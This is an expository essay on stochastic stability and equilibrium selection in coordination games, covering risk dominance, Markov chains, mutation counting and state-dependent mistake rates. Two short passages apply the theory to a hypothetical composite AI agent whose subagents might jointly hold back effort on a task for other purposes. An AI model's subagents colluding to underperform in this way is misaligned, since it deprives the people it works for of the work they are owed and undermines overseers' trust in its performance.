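# Stochastic Stability and Learning Dynamics: Which of Several Equilibria Persists in the Long Run

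## Coordination games and the problem of several equilibria

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's outcome also depends on what the others do. It predicts behavior mainly by finding equilibria, which are patterns of choices in which no participant can do better by changing only their own choice. Many situations have more than one equilibrium. For example, a country's drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either habit sustains itself once most people follow it. Standard theory identifies both as equilibria but gives no reason to expect one over the other.

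Stochastic stability theory studies where a population spends its time over the very long run when its members learn from experience, mostly choose well, and occasionally make mistakes. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), published in the same issue of *Econometrica*, contain the best-known results. They show that rare mistakes can lead a population to spend almost all of its time at a single equilibrium.

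The same problem may arise inside a single AI system. Suppose that training produces a composite agent, a system whose behaviour results from interactions between parts with their own goals (subagents). Two subagents working on a joint task could both commit to it fully, or both hold back effort for other purposes. Either arrangement could sustain itself if neither subagent gained by changing alone. Would only one of them persist as learning continued? If so, could someone who knows the payoffs and the learning rule, but not the training history, predict which one?

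### Two games

In both games below, two players each choose Up or Down without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how much a player values each outcome. Each game has one table for both players, who find their own choice on the left and the other player's along the top.

| Own choice | Game A, other plays Up | Game A, other plays Down | Game B, other plays Up | Game B, other plays Down |
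| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Both games come from Sandholm's 1998 survey, *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*. A player's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff given what the others are doing. In Game A, the best response to Up is Up (a payoff of 2 rather than 0), and the best response to Down is Down (1 rather than 0). Game B has the same best responses, but Up is only slightly better than Down against Up (5 rather than 4).

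In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Up/Up and Down/Down are Nash equilibria in both games. A player's payoff is a for playing Up against Up, b for Up against Down, c for Down against Up and d for Down against Down. A symmetric two-strategy game is a coordination game if a > c and d > b, which means that each player does best by matching the other.

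*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) recounts John Nash's own argument for the equilibrium concept, which requires that a rational prediction be unique and that players who know the prediction have no reason to act against it. Only an equilibrium meets the second requirement. In Game A, two predictions meet it, so the first requirement fails unless something else selects between them. Some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have only one equilibrium. In Sandholm's version, with a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, Down gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Down/Down is therefore the only equilibrium, even though Up/Up would give both players a higher payoff.

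### Where Up and Down pay equally

Evolutionary game theory replaces the two players with a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play over and over. Let x be the share of the population playing Up. On average Up earns ax + b(1 − x) and Down earns cx + d(1 − x). Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives

(a − c)x = (d − b)(1 − x),

and therefore

x* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

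The difference a − c is what a player loses by switching from Up to Down when everyone else plays Up, and d − b is the loss from switching from Down to Up when everyone else plays Down. In Game A these losses are 2 and 1, so x* = 1/3. In Game B they are 1 and 2, so x* = 2/3.

Nobody gains by switching at x*, so it is a third equilibrium. (In the two-player game it corresponds to each player choosing Up at random with probability x*.) It is fragile, because if a few more players in Game A choose Up, Up gives the higher payoff, so others switch to it, which raises its payoff further.

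Suppose that players learn by moving over time to whichever strategy currently has the higher payoff. This takes no foresight, and Sandholm notes that copying players with higher payoffs has the same effect under some assumptions. If the share of players choosing Up starts above x*, it rises until everyone plays Up, and if it starts below x*, it falls until nobody does. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning without mistakes leads to it. In Game A the basin of All Up runs from 1/3 to 1 and is twice as wide as the basin of All Down, while in Game B the basin of All Down is wider.

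The starting point therefore determines which equilibrium the population reaches. Suppose 100 people play Game A, ignoring the small correction for the fact that nobody meets themselves. If 34 of them begin with Up, Up earns an average of 0.68 per match and Down earns 0.66, so everyone eventually plays Up. If only 33 begin with Up, one fewer than before, Up earns 0.66 and Down earns 0.67, so everyone eventually plays Down and earns 1 per match instead of 2.

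This is path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on early events as well as payoffs, so knowing the payoffs is not enough to predict which equilibrium the population will reach. The population now has a convention, an equilibrium of a coordination game that it has settled on and expects to continue. Learning without mistakes cannot move the population out of a convention, because anyone who tried the other strategy alone would do worse.

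### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to choose among equilibria by reasoning about the payoffs alone. Their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, sets out a procedure for picking one equilibrium in every game, based largely on two criteria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium, in a symmetric two-strategy game, is the one whose strategy is best when the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy.

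| | Game A | Game B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff at Up/Up and at Down/Down | 2 and 1 | 5 and 2 |
| Average payoff of Up and of Down against a coin flip | 1 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 3 |
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | Up/Up | Up/Up |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | Up/Up | Down/Down |

The criteria agree in Game A and conflict in Game B. Facing an opponent who flips a coin is the same as facing a population with x = 1/2, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger basin of attraction. It is All Up when x* is below one half and All Down when x* is above one half.

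*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the general test for games in which the two players have different payoffs. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies the two players' losses from deviating unilaterally. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In Game B, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 2 = 4.

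The word "risk" can mislead here. A very cautious player might consider only the worst case, a rule called maximin, which Mohammadi and colleagues treat separately from risk dominance. In Game A the worst case is 0 for both strategies, so maximin does not choose between them, while risk dominance selects Up.

Game theorists call games like Game B "stag hunts", after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Van Damme uses the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 (in the order a, b, c, d), and Yildiz's MIT lecture slides, *Learning*, use 3, 0, 2 and 2. The payoff from joint success falls from 5 in Game B to 4 and then 3, but in all three games a player who deviates alone loses 1 at the stag equilibrium and 2 at the hare equilibrium. The tipping share is therefore 2/3 in each game, and people who only follow best responses will behave identically in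 all three.

Subtracting 4 from both of the payoffs a player can get against Up in Game B leaves every best response unchanged, because neither choice gains on the other. The resulting payoffs are 1, 0, 0 and 2, which is Game A with the names of the strategies swapped. Harsanyi and Selten's axioms require risk dominance to be the same in any two games with the same best responses. Payoff dominance can differ between such games, since Up/Up is the better equilibrium in Game B but the worse one in the transformed game. It depends on exactly the information that best-response learning ignores, which is a first reason to expect that learning might favour risk dominance when the two conflict. The loss in payoff can be considerable. In Game B the average payoff across the population is 2 + 3x², where x is the share playing Up, so it is lowest when everyone plays Down.

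For games like Game B, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance precedence, arguing that rational players can count on each other's collective rationality. Van Damme is understandably not fully convinced, since a player who sees more than one chance in three that the other will play Down does better by playing Down.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking beforehand cannot create trust where there was none. In Game B, each player wants the other to choose Up, because it brings 5 instead of 0 to a player who chooses Up and 4 instead of 2 to one who chooses Down. Players would therefore promise to play Up whether or not they meant to, so the promise carries no information.

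Van Damme and Hans Carlsson developed a direct argument for the risk-dominant choice. Let Up pay 4 against Up and 0 against Down, and let Down pay y + 1 against Up and y against Down. Each player observes y with a slight error. Whatever the other player does, Up is best if y is clearly below 0, and Down is best if y is clearly above 3. If a player observes a value just above 0, there is roughly an even chance that the other player saw a lower value, at which Up is the only sensible choice. An even chance of facing Up is enough to make Up the best response here too.

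Repeating this step extends the region where both play Up, and the same reasoning from the other end extends the region where both play Down. The regions meet at y = 1.5, where the risk-dominant equilibrium changes. Van Damme's stag hunt has y = 2, so its players would choose Down.

Harsanyi later stopped giving priority to payoff dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) measures how strong each player's incentive is to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one.

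### Markov chains and long-run shares

These arguments concern players who reason their way to an answer. Modeling a population that learns by trial and error requires a different tool, the Markov chain, which is a process that moves between states at random. The probabilities for its next step depend only on its present state.

Suppose a club meets every week in one of two cafés. If it is at the first café, it moves to the second the following week with probability 0.1. If it is at the second, it moves back with probability 0.3. When the club starts at the first café, the probability of finding it there is 0.9 after one week, 0.84 after two and 0.804 after three. When it starts at the second, the probability of finding it at the first is 0.3 after one week, 0.48 after two and 0.588 after three. Both forecasts approach 0.75, and after ten weeks they differ by less than one percentage point.

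That figure follows because, over a long period, the club must leave the first café as often as it returns. If m is the share of weeks it spends there, then 0.1m = 0.3(1 − m), which gives m = 3/4. The shares 3/4 and 1/4 are the chain's stationary distribution, the share of time a random process spends in each state over the long run. The club keeps moving, but its long-run shares are fixed and do not depend on where it first met. In general, if p is the probability of leaving the first state and q the probability of leaving the second, the first state's share is q/(p + q). This depends only on the ratio of p to q, so if both moves were a hundred times rarer, the shares would still be 3/4 and 1/4, though the club would stay far longer at each café before moving.

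A population that has settled at All Up or All Down is a chain of the same kind, with the two conventions as its states. When nobody makes mistakes, the population never leaves the convention it starts in, so p and q are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. Every division of time between the two conventions then satisfies the balance. Mistakes make p and q positive, and however small p and q are, the long-run shares then have definite values that do not depend on where the population began.

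## Theory: how rare mistakes select one equilibrium

*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) brought stochastic stability into evolutionary game theory. Until then, the field's main test was whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that when almost everyone uses it, a small group using another strategy does worse. In Game A, All Up and All Down both pass this test, and both are attractors, since learning brings the population back after a small disturbance.

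These tests involve a single disturbance followed by time to recover, whereas Foster and Young considered disturbances that never stop. Eventually a run of disturbances in the same direction will carry the population from one basin of attraction into the other. No equilibrium lasts forever, so we compare equilibria by how much time the population spends at each. A state is stochastically stable if its share of long-run time does not approach zero as the disturbances become vanishingly rare.

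Their model added random shocks to the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, points out that this puts the noise in the population's overall shares, while the 1993 models put it in individuals' decisions. The second approach makes the analysis much easier to follow, because individual mistakes can be counted.

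Blume also proves that as mistakes become rarer, the long-run shares approach a definite limit, and that this limit is a possible long-run division of time for the process without mistakes. The population therefore settles, in the limit, only where learning alone could already have led it. Game theorists had previously used small "trembles" to discard implausible equilibria, but those were hypothetical mistakes that players considered in their reasoning, whereas here the mistakes actually happen and move the population.

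### Ten students and two computer systems

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Mailath and colleagues, makes three assumptions. The first is inertia, which means that people do not all reconsider their choices all the time. The second is myopia, which means that those who do reconsider respond to what the population is doing now, without forecasting. Inertia makes myopia more reasonable, because if few people change in any period, today's mix of strategies is a decent guide to tomorrow's. The third is mutation, which means that in every period each player independently switches strategy with a small probability ε for reasons unrelated to payoffs.

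Their introductory example is a dormitory of ten students, each of whom uses one of two incompatible computer systems. Students meet in pairs to work together, and the payoffs are those of Game A, where Up is the better system and Down is the worse. A mutation might occur when a student moves out and a newcomer arrives with a different computer.

If four students use Up, each has three fellow users among the other nine students, so Up earns an average of 6/9. Each Down user has five fellow users and earns 5/9. Up earns more, so it spreads to all ten students. With only three Up users, the averages are 4/9 for Up and 6/9 for Down, and Up dies out. Leaving All Down therefore takes four mutations, and leaving All Up takes seven, because Up has to fall from ten users to three.

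In the simplest version, everyone who wants to switch does so within the period. The dormitory then starts each round of mutations at either All Up or All Down, and is a two-state chain like the club with its two cafés. Let p be the probability of leaving All Up in a given period and q the probability of leaving All Down. When ε is small,

q ≈ 210ε⁴ and p ≈ 120ε⁷,

where 210 is the number of ways to pick four students out of ten and 120 the number of ways to pick seven. The share of time at All Down is p/(p + q), and the ratio of p to q is about (4/7)ε³.

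| Mutation rate ε | Long-run share of All Down |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 0.00006% |

As ε goes to zero, so do p and q, but p goes much faster. All Up therefore takes the whole of long-run time in the limit, even if the dormitory began at All Down. (The waits are another matter: at ε = 0.1 the dormitory needs 78 periods on average to leave All Down and over 100,000 to leave All Up.)

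If students switch only gradually, the dormitory also spends time at mixtures of the two systems. Blume handles this by looking at the process only when it visits one of the two conventions. The ratio of time at All Up to time at All Down is the chance that the process, starting from All Down, reaches All Up before returning to All Down, divided by the chance that, starting from All Up, it reaches All Down before returning to All Up. Slow adjustment lets mutations accumulate over several periods instead of arriving together, but the move still needs at least four of them in one direction and seven in the other, so the speed of adjustment does not change which convention is selected.

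### Finding the winner with trees

With more than two equilibria, comparing two numbers is not enough, because an equilibrium that is easy to leave may lead only to another that is hard to leave. Both 1993 papers handle this with a method that the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed for physical systems with small random disturbances.

1. For every ordered pair of states, work out the cost of an arrow from the first to the second: the least number of mutations that can produce the move in one period, after learning has done its part. A move that learning makes unaided costs nothing.
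2. Pick one state as the root. A tree for that root has exactly one arrow out of every other state, arranged so that following the arrows from anywhere ends at the root.
3. Add up the costs of the arrows in each such tree and keep the lowest total.
4. Repeat for every possible root. The states whose lowest total is smallest are stochastically stable.

Mailath and colleagues illustrate this with six players, where leaving All Down takes three mistakes and leaving All Up takes four. Game A's payoffs give the same numbers in a population of six. Learning leads to All Up when three or more players choose Up, and to All Down when two or fewer do. A tree with All Up as its root therefore needs only one arrow that requires mistakes, from zero Up players to three, and the other arrows follow from learning. A tree with All Down as its root needs an arrow from six Up players to two, which requires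 four mistakes.

| Number playing Up at the root | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the cheapest tree | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The tree rooted at All Up has the lowest total resistance, so All Up is the only stochastically stable state. The states with five Up players and with none (All Down) both have a total resistance of 4, but for different reasons. The state with five Up players occurs when one player has just left All Up by mistake, and it lasts one period. All Down is a convention that can last a long time, but the population rarely reaches it.

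This works because there is an exact formula for the long-run shares of any finite Markov chain in which every state can be reached from every other. Each tree has a weight, which is the product of the one-period probabilities of all its arrows. The long-run share of a state z is the total weight of the trees rooted at z, divided by the sum of these totals for all states. In the café example, the only tree rooted at the first café is the arrow from the second café, with probability 0.3, and the only tree rooted at the second is the arrow back, with probability 0.1. The first café's share is therefore 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 3/4, as before.

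The proof starts by adding an arrow out of z to a tree rooted at z, which creates a diagram with exactly one loop, passing through z. Removing the loop's arrow into z instead leaves a tree rooted at the state just before z on the loop. Summed over all such diagrams, the flow out of z equals the flow into z, which is the balance condition that long-run shares must meet.

When mutations are rare, an arrow that requires k mutations has a probability of roughly a constant times εᵏ. The product for a tree is then roughly a constant times ε raised to the tree's total number of mutations. As ε shrinks, the trees with the fewest mutations far outweigh all the others. In the six-player game, the share of All Down relative to All Up shrinks in proportion to ε, because their minimum mutation counts differ by one. In the dormitory, which has a larger population, the counts differ by three, so the ratio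 shrinks like ε³ and selection is much sharper.

### When the larger basin wins

The same count works for any symmetric two-strategy coordination game. With N players, and payoffs a, b, c and d as before, Up earns more than Down when the number of Up players is above

z* = (N(d − b) + a − d) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

Leaving All Down takes about z* mutations, and leaving All Up takes about N − z*, so All Up is harder to leave if z* is below N/2. When N is large, z*/N is close to the tipping share x*, so the condition becomes x* < 1/2, which is the condition for Up to be risk-dominant. This is the main theorem of Mailath and colleagues. In a large enough population, the long-run share of time spent at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which has the larger basin of attraction, approaches one as mutations become rare.

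In a small population, the risk-dominant equilibrium may not be selected. With payoffs of 10, 0, 7 and 2 (in the order a, b, c, d), Up is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, with a tipping share of 2/5. In a population of ten, however, z* is 5.6, so it takes six mutations to leave All Down and only five to leave All Up, and All Down is selected. This happens because the adjustment rule compares the average earnings of the two groups, and since nobody meets themselves, an Up player has one fewer Up player to meet than a Down player does. In a population of twenty, this effect is too small to change the result, and All Up is selected.

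If both strategies have the same worst-case payoff, as in Game A, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant, so by the theorem the population ends up where everyone is best off. (Equal worst cases require b = c, which reduces a − c > d − b to a > d.) In Game B, with a population of ten, leaving All Up takes three mutations and leaving All Down takes eight, so the population spends nearly all its time at All Down, earning 2 per match when it could be earning 5.

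When a = d and b = c, as with driving on the left or the right, renaming the strategies leaves the game unchanged. In the long run, each convention therefore prevails half the time, and both are stochastically stable. At almost any moment nearly everyone follows the same convention, but the payoffs don't determine which one.

### Learning from a sample of the past

Young reached the same conclusion from a different account of learning, called adaptive play. The players need no common knowledge and only a little rationality. Each role in the game, such as buyer or seller, has its own class of people. In each period, one randomly chosen person from each class plays the game. Each player first looks at k records drawn at random from the last m plays, then plays a best response to how often the other side chose each strategy in that sample. The state of the process is the list of the last m plays.

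A convention in this model is a list in which the same equilibrium appears m times in a row and each player has only one best response to it. Every sample then contains only that equilibrium, so everyone keeps playing it as long as no one makes a mistake.

For the population to get there, k has to be sufficiently smaller than m. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, explains why with a game in which exactly one of two players should yield, such as two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. If one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets √2. If both yield or neither does, both get nothing. Suppose that the drivers in every remembered meeting failed to coordinate, and that new drivers read the entire record. Since both sides yielded equally often, the new drivers see the same history and make the same choice. They fail again, and so does every pair after them. A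 tie between the two choices might break the pattern, but it would require the other side to have yielded in a fraction √2 − 1 of the records, which is impossible because that number is irrational.

If the drivers see only part of the record, one may sample meetings where the opposing side mostly yielded, while the other driver samples meetings where the opposing side mostly did not. They then choose differently and get across. With some luck in the samples, later pairs repeat this outcome until it fills the memory. Bokrantz sketches Young's proof that the process must eventually reach a convention. For some M and some p > 0, the process reaches a convention within M periods with probability at least p, whatever state it starts from. After r stretches of M periods, the probability of having reached a convention is at least 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, which approaches 1 as r grows.

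The proof covers weakly acyclic games. From any combination of strategies in such a game, players can switch to best responses one at a time and reach an equilibrium where everyone has a unique best response. Coordination games belong to this class. In other games, players' best responses can cycle forever.

Without mistakes, which convention forms depends on history. Young then lets each player occasionally choose at random. The resistance of a move from one convention to another is the smallest number of mistakes that can cause it. In a stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, suppose each hunter samples ten records. If the sample contains three Hares and seven Stags, Stag is still the better choice, with a total payoff of 28 to Hare's 27. With four Hares, Hare is better, 26 to 24.

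Suppose everyone hunts stag, and hunters from one class choose Hare by mistake in four periods in a row. Hunters from the other class may happen to sample all four of those records, in which case they choose Hare deliberately. If this continues for ten periods, hunters from the first class may draw a sample of only Hares and choose Hare too. No further mistakes are needed. These runs of samples may be unlikely, but their probability does not shrink as mistakes become rarer, so they add nothing to the resistance. The move from Stag to Hare therefore has a resistance of 4. The move from Hare to Stag has a resistance of 7, because a sample must contain seven Stags before Stag becomes the better choice. Since this resistance is higher, the risk-dominant hare convention is stochastically stable.

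In adaptive play, four mistakes are enough to leave the stag convention, however many people are in each class, because only a small sample of remembered plays has to change, not the current behavior of the whole population. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, a population of ten thousand stag hunters would need about 3,300 mutations to do the same.

Adaptive play also applies to games in which the two roles have different payoffs. Suppose that player i loses uᵢ by deviating alone from one equilibrium and vᵢ by deviating alone from the other. Player i abandons the first equilibrium when the share of sampled records showing the other equilibrium's action reaches uᵢ/(uᵢ + vᵢ). The equilibrium is easiest to leave through the player with the lower threshold. Comparing the lower thresholds for the two equilibria shows that the first is harder to leave exactly when u₁u₂ > v₁v₂, which is the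 general test for risk dominance.

For games with more than two conventions, Young applies the tree method to the conventions themselves, weighting each arrow by its resistance. A convention's stochastic potential is the smallest total resistance of any tree rooted at it, and the conventions with the lowest stochastic potential are stochastically stable.

The agreement between the two models depends on their details. Sjaak Hurkens studied a version in which players sample with replacement, so the same record can appear many times in one sample. As Bokrantz explains, a single mistake can then overturn either convention in the stag hunt. The resistances are equal, so both conventions keep a positive share of long-run time, and the link with risk dominance disappears. Both of the 1993 models also assume that mistakes are equally likely in every state, and their results depend heavily on this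 assumption.

### More than two strategies

Kandori and Rob (1995), in *Evolution of Equilibria in the Long-Run*, extended the first model to games with any number of strategies and gave a general algorithm for finding the long-run equilibrium. A simple condition often makes the algorithm unnecessary. A strategy is 1/2-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least half of the others play it, whatever the rest do. Maruta (1995), in *On the Relationship Between Risk-Dominance and Stochastic Stability*, proved that if a coordination game has an equilibrium in which everyone plays such a strategy, both 1993 models select it.

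The tree method shows why a 1/2-dominant strategy D is selected. Any tree rooted at another convention contains an arrow out of All D, which in a large population requires more than half of the players to mutate. Replacing that arrow with one from the tree's root to All D, which requires at most half of them to mutate, gives a tree rooted at All D that needs fewer mutations in total. So no other convention can have the lowest total.

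In a pure coordination game, where players earn something only by matching, the best equilibrium meets this condition. Suppose matching on three different strategies pays 3, 2 and 1. When half the others play the strategy that pays 3, it earns 1.5 on average, and neither alternative can earn more than 1. So the population settles on the best equilibrium.

For two strategies, 1/2-dominance is the same as risk dominance. For three or more, it is stricter than beating every other strategy in a head-to-head comparison. Young constructed a game in which the strategy that wins all these comparisons is not stochastically stable. The payoffs below produce such a game.

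| Own choice | Other plays Red | Other plays Green | Other plays Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Blue | 0 | 5 | 8 |

All Red, All Green and All Blue are equilibria. All Blue has the highest payoff and risk-dominates each of the others. A player who deviates alone from Blue to Green loses 3, while one who deviates alone from Green to Blue loses 2. The losses are 8 from Blue to Red and 6 from Red to Blue. If either Green or Red were removed from the game, All Blue would persist in the long run.

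Now suppose that players use adaptive play and sample 40 records. The moves that matter are these.

| Move | Cheapest mistakes | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Red to All Green | Green | 5 |
| All Green to All Blue | Blue | 16 |
| All Blue to All Green | Red | 15 |

Moving from Blue to Green takes the fewest mistakes when the mistakes are choices of Red. With 15 Reds and 25 Blues in the sample, Blue earns 25 × 8 = 200 in total, because it gets nothing against Red. Green earns 5 against either, which also comes to 200, so Green is a best response. If the mistakes were choices of Green, it would take 24. Red determines the outcome because Blue does so badly against it, even though hardly anyone plays Red in the long run.

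The tree rooted at All Green that requires the fewest mistakes has arrows from Red to Green and from Blue to Green, for a total of 5 + 15 = 20. For All Blue, the arrows run from Red to Green and from Green to Blue, for a total of 5 + 16 = 21. Moving to All Red takes many more mistakes, because playing Green always earns at least 5, while playing Red earns that much only if at least five-sixths of the sample is Red. The lowest total for All Red is 50. All Green is therefore the only stochastically stable convention, by a margin of one mistake in a sample of 40.

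*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) offers a test that avoids listing trees. The radius of a convention is the minimum number of mistakes needed to leave its basin, and its coradius is the minimum number needed to reach that basin from the state that requires the most. If a convention's radius exceeds its coradius, it is the only stochastically stable one. All Green meets this condition, with a radius of 16 and a coradius of 15. When the test is inconclusive, the trees are still necessary.

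### More than two players at a time

Selecting one equilibrium is harder when a game has three or more players. *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games* (Maruta and Okada, 2007) studies adaptive play in games where each player chooses A or B. It starts from a puzzle that Young raised in 1998 about unanimity games, in which players earn something only if they all choose the same strategy. In some four-player unanimity games, both equilibria are stochastically stable even when one pays far more.

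Suppose four players each earn 2 if all choose A, 3 if all choose B, and 0 otherwise, and each player samples ten records. Starting from all A, mistakes can make B a best response in two basic ways. In the first, a player's three opponents all choose B by mistake in the same four of the ten records. Against this sample, A earns 6 × 2 = 12 and B earns 4 × 3 = 12, so twelve mistakes make B as good as A. In the second, just one player chooses B by mistake in all ten records. Neither strategy can then produce unanimity against this sample, so both earn 0 and B is a best response for the other players. This takes only ten mistakes.

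Starting from all B, the first way takes six records with three mistakes each, or 18 in total. The second way again takes ten. The minimum is therefore ten mistakes in both directions, so both equilibria are stochastically stable even though B's payoff is 1.5 times A's. Concentrating mistakes in a few records takes fewer mistakes to leave all A only when B's payoff is more than twice A's.

A small change in payoffs can break these ties. If A also gives a tiny payoff when two or three of the four players choose it, with no other change to the game, one player who persistently chooses A by mistake now gives the others a positive incentive to follow, while one who persistently chooses B does not. Maruta and Okada show that all A then becomes the only stochastically stable equilibrium, however small the added payoff, as long as the payoff from unanimous B is less than twice that from unanimous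 A. Adding the tiny payoff to B instead selects all B.

So the payoffs when the group is evenly or almost evenly split can outweigh a sizable difference in payoff between the equilibria. This would make it harder to predict which equilibrium persists in a composite agent with several subagents. Besides the payoffs at each equilibrium, we would need to know the payoffs near an even split, and the system spends almost no time there.

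Maruta and Okada call it "dubious" to assume that the equilibrium with the largest basin is selected outside two-player, two-strategy games. They note that Kim's 1996 analysis, which used the random matching of Mailath and colleagues, found that a unique equilibrium is selected in symmetric games with many players. They attribute the disagreement to the learning process. With random matching in one population, a mutant can appear in any role, so mistakes spread evenly over the groups that meet. In adaptive play, each role has its own history, and all the mistakes can occur in a single role.

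## Theory: how the kind of noise changes the winner

Counting mistakes identifies the winner only if every mistake has the same small probability ε, whatever the population is doing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, challenged this assumption. Most authors who explain mutations describe them as experiments, and people surely experiment less when they are earning high payoffs or have more experience. If mutations are instead calculation errors, they should be more common in complicated situations. In both cases, the mistake rate depends on the state of the population.

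### Mistake rates that differ between states

In the dormitory of ten students, leaving All Down takes four mistakes and leaving All Up takes seven. Suppose that users of the better system are more careless, so that each student makes a mistake with probability ε at All Up but only ε² at All Down. The seven mistakes needed to leave All Up then have a probability proportional to ε⁷, and the four needed to leave All Down have a probability proportional to (ε²)⁴ = ε⁸. The resistances are now 7 and 8, so All Down wins even though it is the worse system.

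| Mistake rate ε at All Up | Long-run share of All Down, same rate at All Down | Long-run share of All Down, rate ε² at All Down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 0.00006% | 98% |

Bergin and Lipman's own example works in the opposite direction. Its payoffs are 8, 0, 4 and 6 (in the order a, b, c, d), so Up is payoff-dominant and Down is risk-dominant. At All Up everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game and has little reason to experiment. Let the mistake rate be ε^α in the basin of All Up and ε elsewhere. In a large population, All Up is selected once α exceeds 3/2, the ratio of the loss from deviating alone at All Down (6) to the loss at All Up (4). In Game B the same calculation gives a cutoff of 2.

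Bergin and Lipman's theorem is much more general and applies to any division of long-run time that is possible without mistakes, such as all of it at one strict equilibrium, or 30% at one and 70% at another. For any such division, some set of arbitrarily small mistake rates produces long-run shares arbitrarily close to it. With two conventions, this follows from the café formula, in which the shares depend only on the ratio of the two leaving probabilities, p and q. If we can set the mistake rate separately at each convention, we can give p and q any ratio while keeping both tiny. For more than two conventions, they use a fixed-point argument. Assuming that mistakes are rare therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium persists unless we also restrict how mistake rates vary between states.

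This works only if the rates shrink at different speeds. If mistakes at All Up are always ten times as likely as at All Down, the resistances are still 7 and 4, and All Up wins in the limit. However, p includes the factor of ten raised to the seventh power. In the dormitory, play then spends most of its time at All Up in the long run only if the mistake rate at All Down is below about 0.006. Real mistake rates are not vanishingly small, so a fixed ratio between them can greatly affect the long-run outcome even though it doesn't change which equilibrium wins in the limit.

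Bergin and Lipman also cite a related result by Blume, in which the mistake rate at a state falls quickly with the number of past visits. Whichever convention the population visits often early on becomes very hard to leave, so the long-run outcome again depends on the path taken. This matters for machine learning, where exploration often depends on estimated values and the noise in gradient training varies with the parameters.

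### Giving mistakes a cause

The natural reply is that mistake rates cannot be just anything, because they have causes. van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, model players with unsteady hands who can steady them at a cost. A player who chooses mistake probability ε pays δv(ε), where the cost v rises without limit as ε approaches zero and δ measures how much this cost matters compared with the game's payoffs. If a mistake would lose the player l, the best choice of ε satisfies

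−v′(ε) = l/δ.

In the paper's example, v(ε) = ε − ln ε, which gives ε = δ/(δ + l). Mistakes become rare as δ shrinks, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In Game A a mistake loses twice as much payoff at All Up as at All Down, so for small δ it is about half as likely at All Up. Because this ratio stays near one half as δ shrinks, the resistances of the 1993 models still apply.

There is also a simpler argument for symmetric two-strategy games. A mistake loses more payoff at the risk-dominant equilibrium, so if people make mistakes less often when they have more to lose, mistakes will be rarer there. That equilibrium already has the larger basin of attraction, and rarer mistakes make it even harder to leave. To show that it is the only equilibrium selected in Young's adaptive play, van Damme and Weibull need regularity conditions on control costs. In an example where these conditions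 fail, the risk-dominant equilibrium is still stochastically stable but need not be the only one that is.

I do not think this fully answers the objection, because the result depends on what players pay attention to. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from players focusing on payoff losses when they choose their mistake rates, not from the costs of control. In Game B, a player at All Up earns 5 and would lose 1 by deviating, while a player at All Down earns 2 and would lose 2. Players who are more careful when a mistake would lose them more will make fewer mistakes at All Down, but players who stop experimenting when they are doing well will make fewer at All Up. Both habits seem plausible, and they favour opposite equilibria.

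Ille's *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* studies adaptive play in which players with more to lose make fewer errors. If the error rate at a convention is ε^γ, the resistance of leaving it is multiplied by γ. In symmetric games, the risk-dominant convention takes more mistakes to leave and also has the larger γ, so it is still the one predicted to persist. The prediction can change when the two roles have different payoffs. In symmetric games, drawing larger samples when there is more to lose has the same effect as making fewer errors, but this is not always true in asymmetric games.

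Ille also questions the assumption that the error rate goes to zero when a mistake barely lowers a player's payoff, since players then have little reason to avoid it. If the two basins of attraction are also about the same size, the population can end up fluctuating around a mixture of the strategies without settling on a convention.

Which equilibrium is selected also depends on who interacts with whom. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi show in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that Bergin and Lipman's objection can be overcome when people interact locally. For any given pattern of mistake rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is then the only one selected once the population is large enough.

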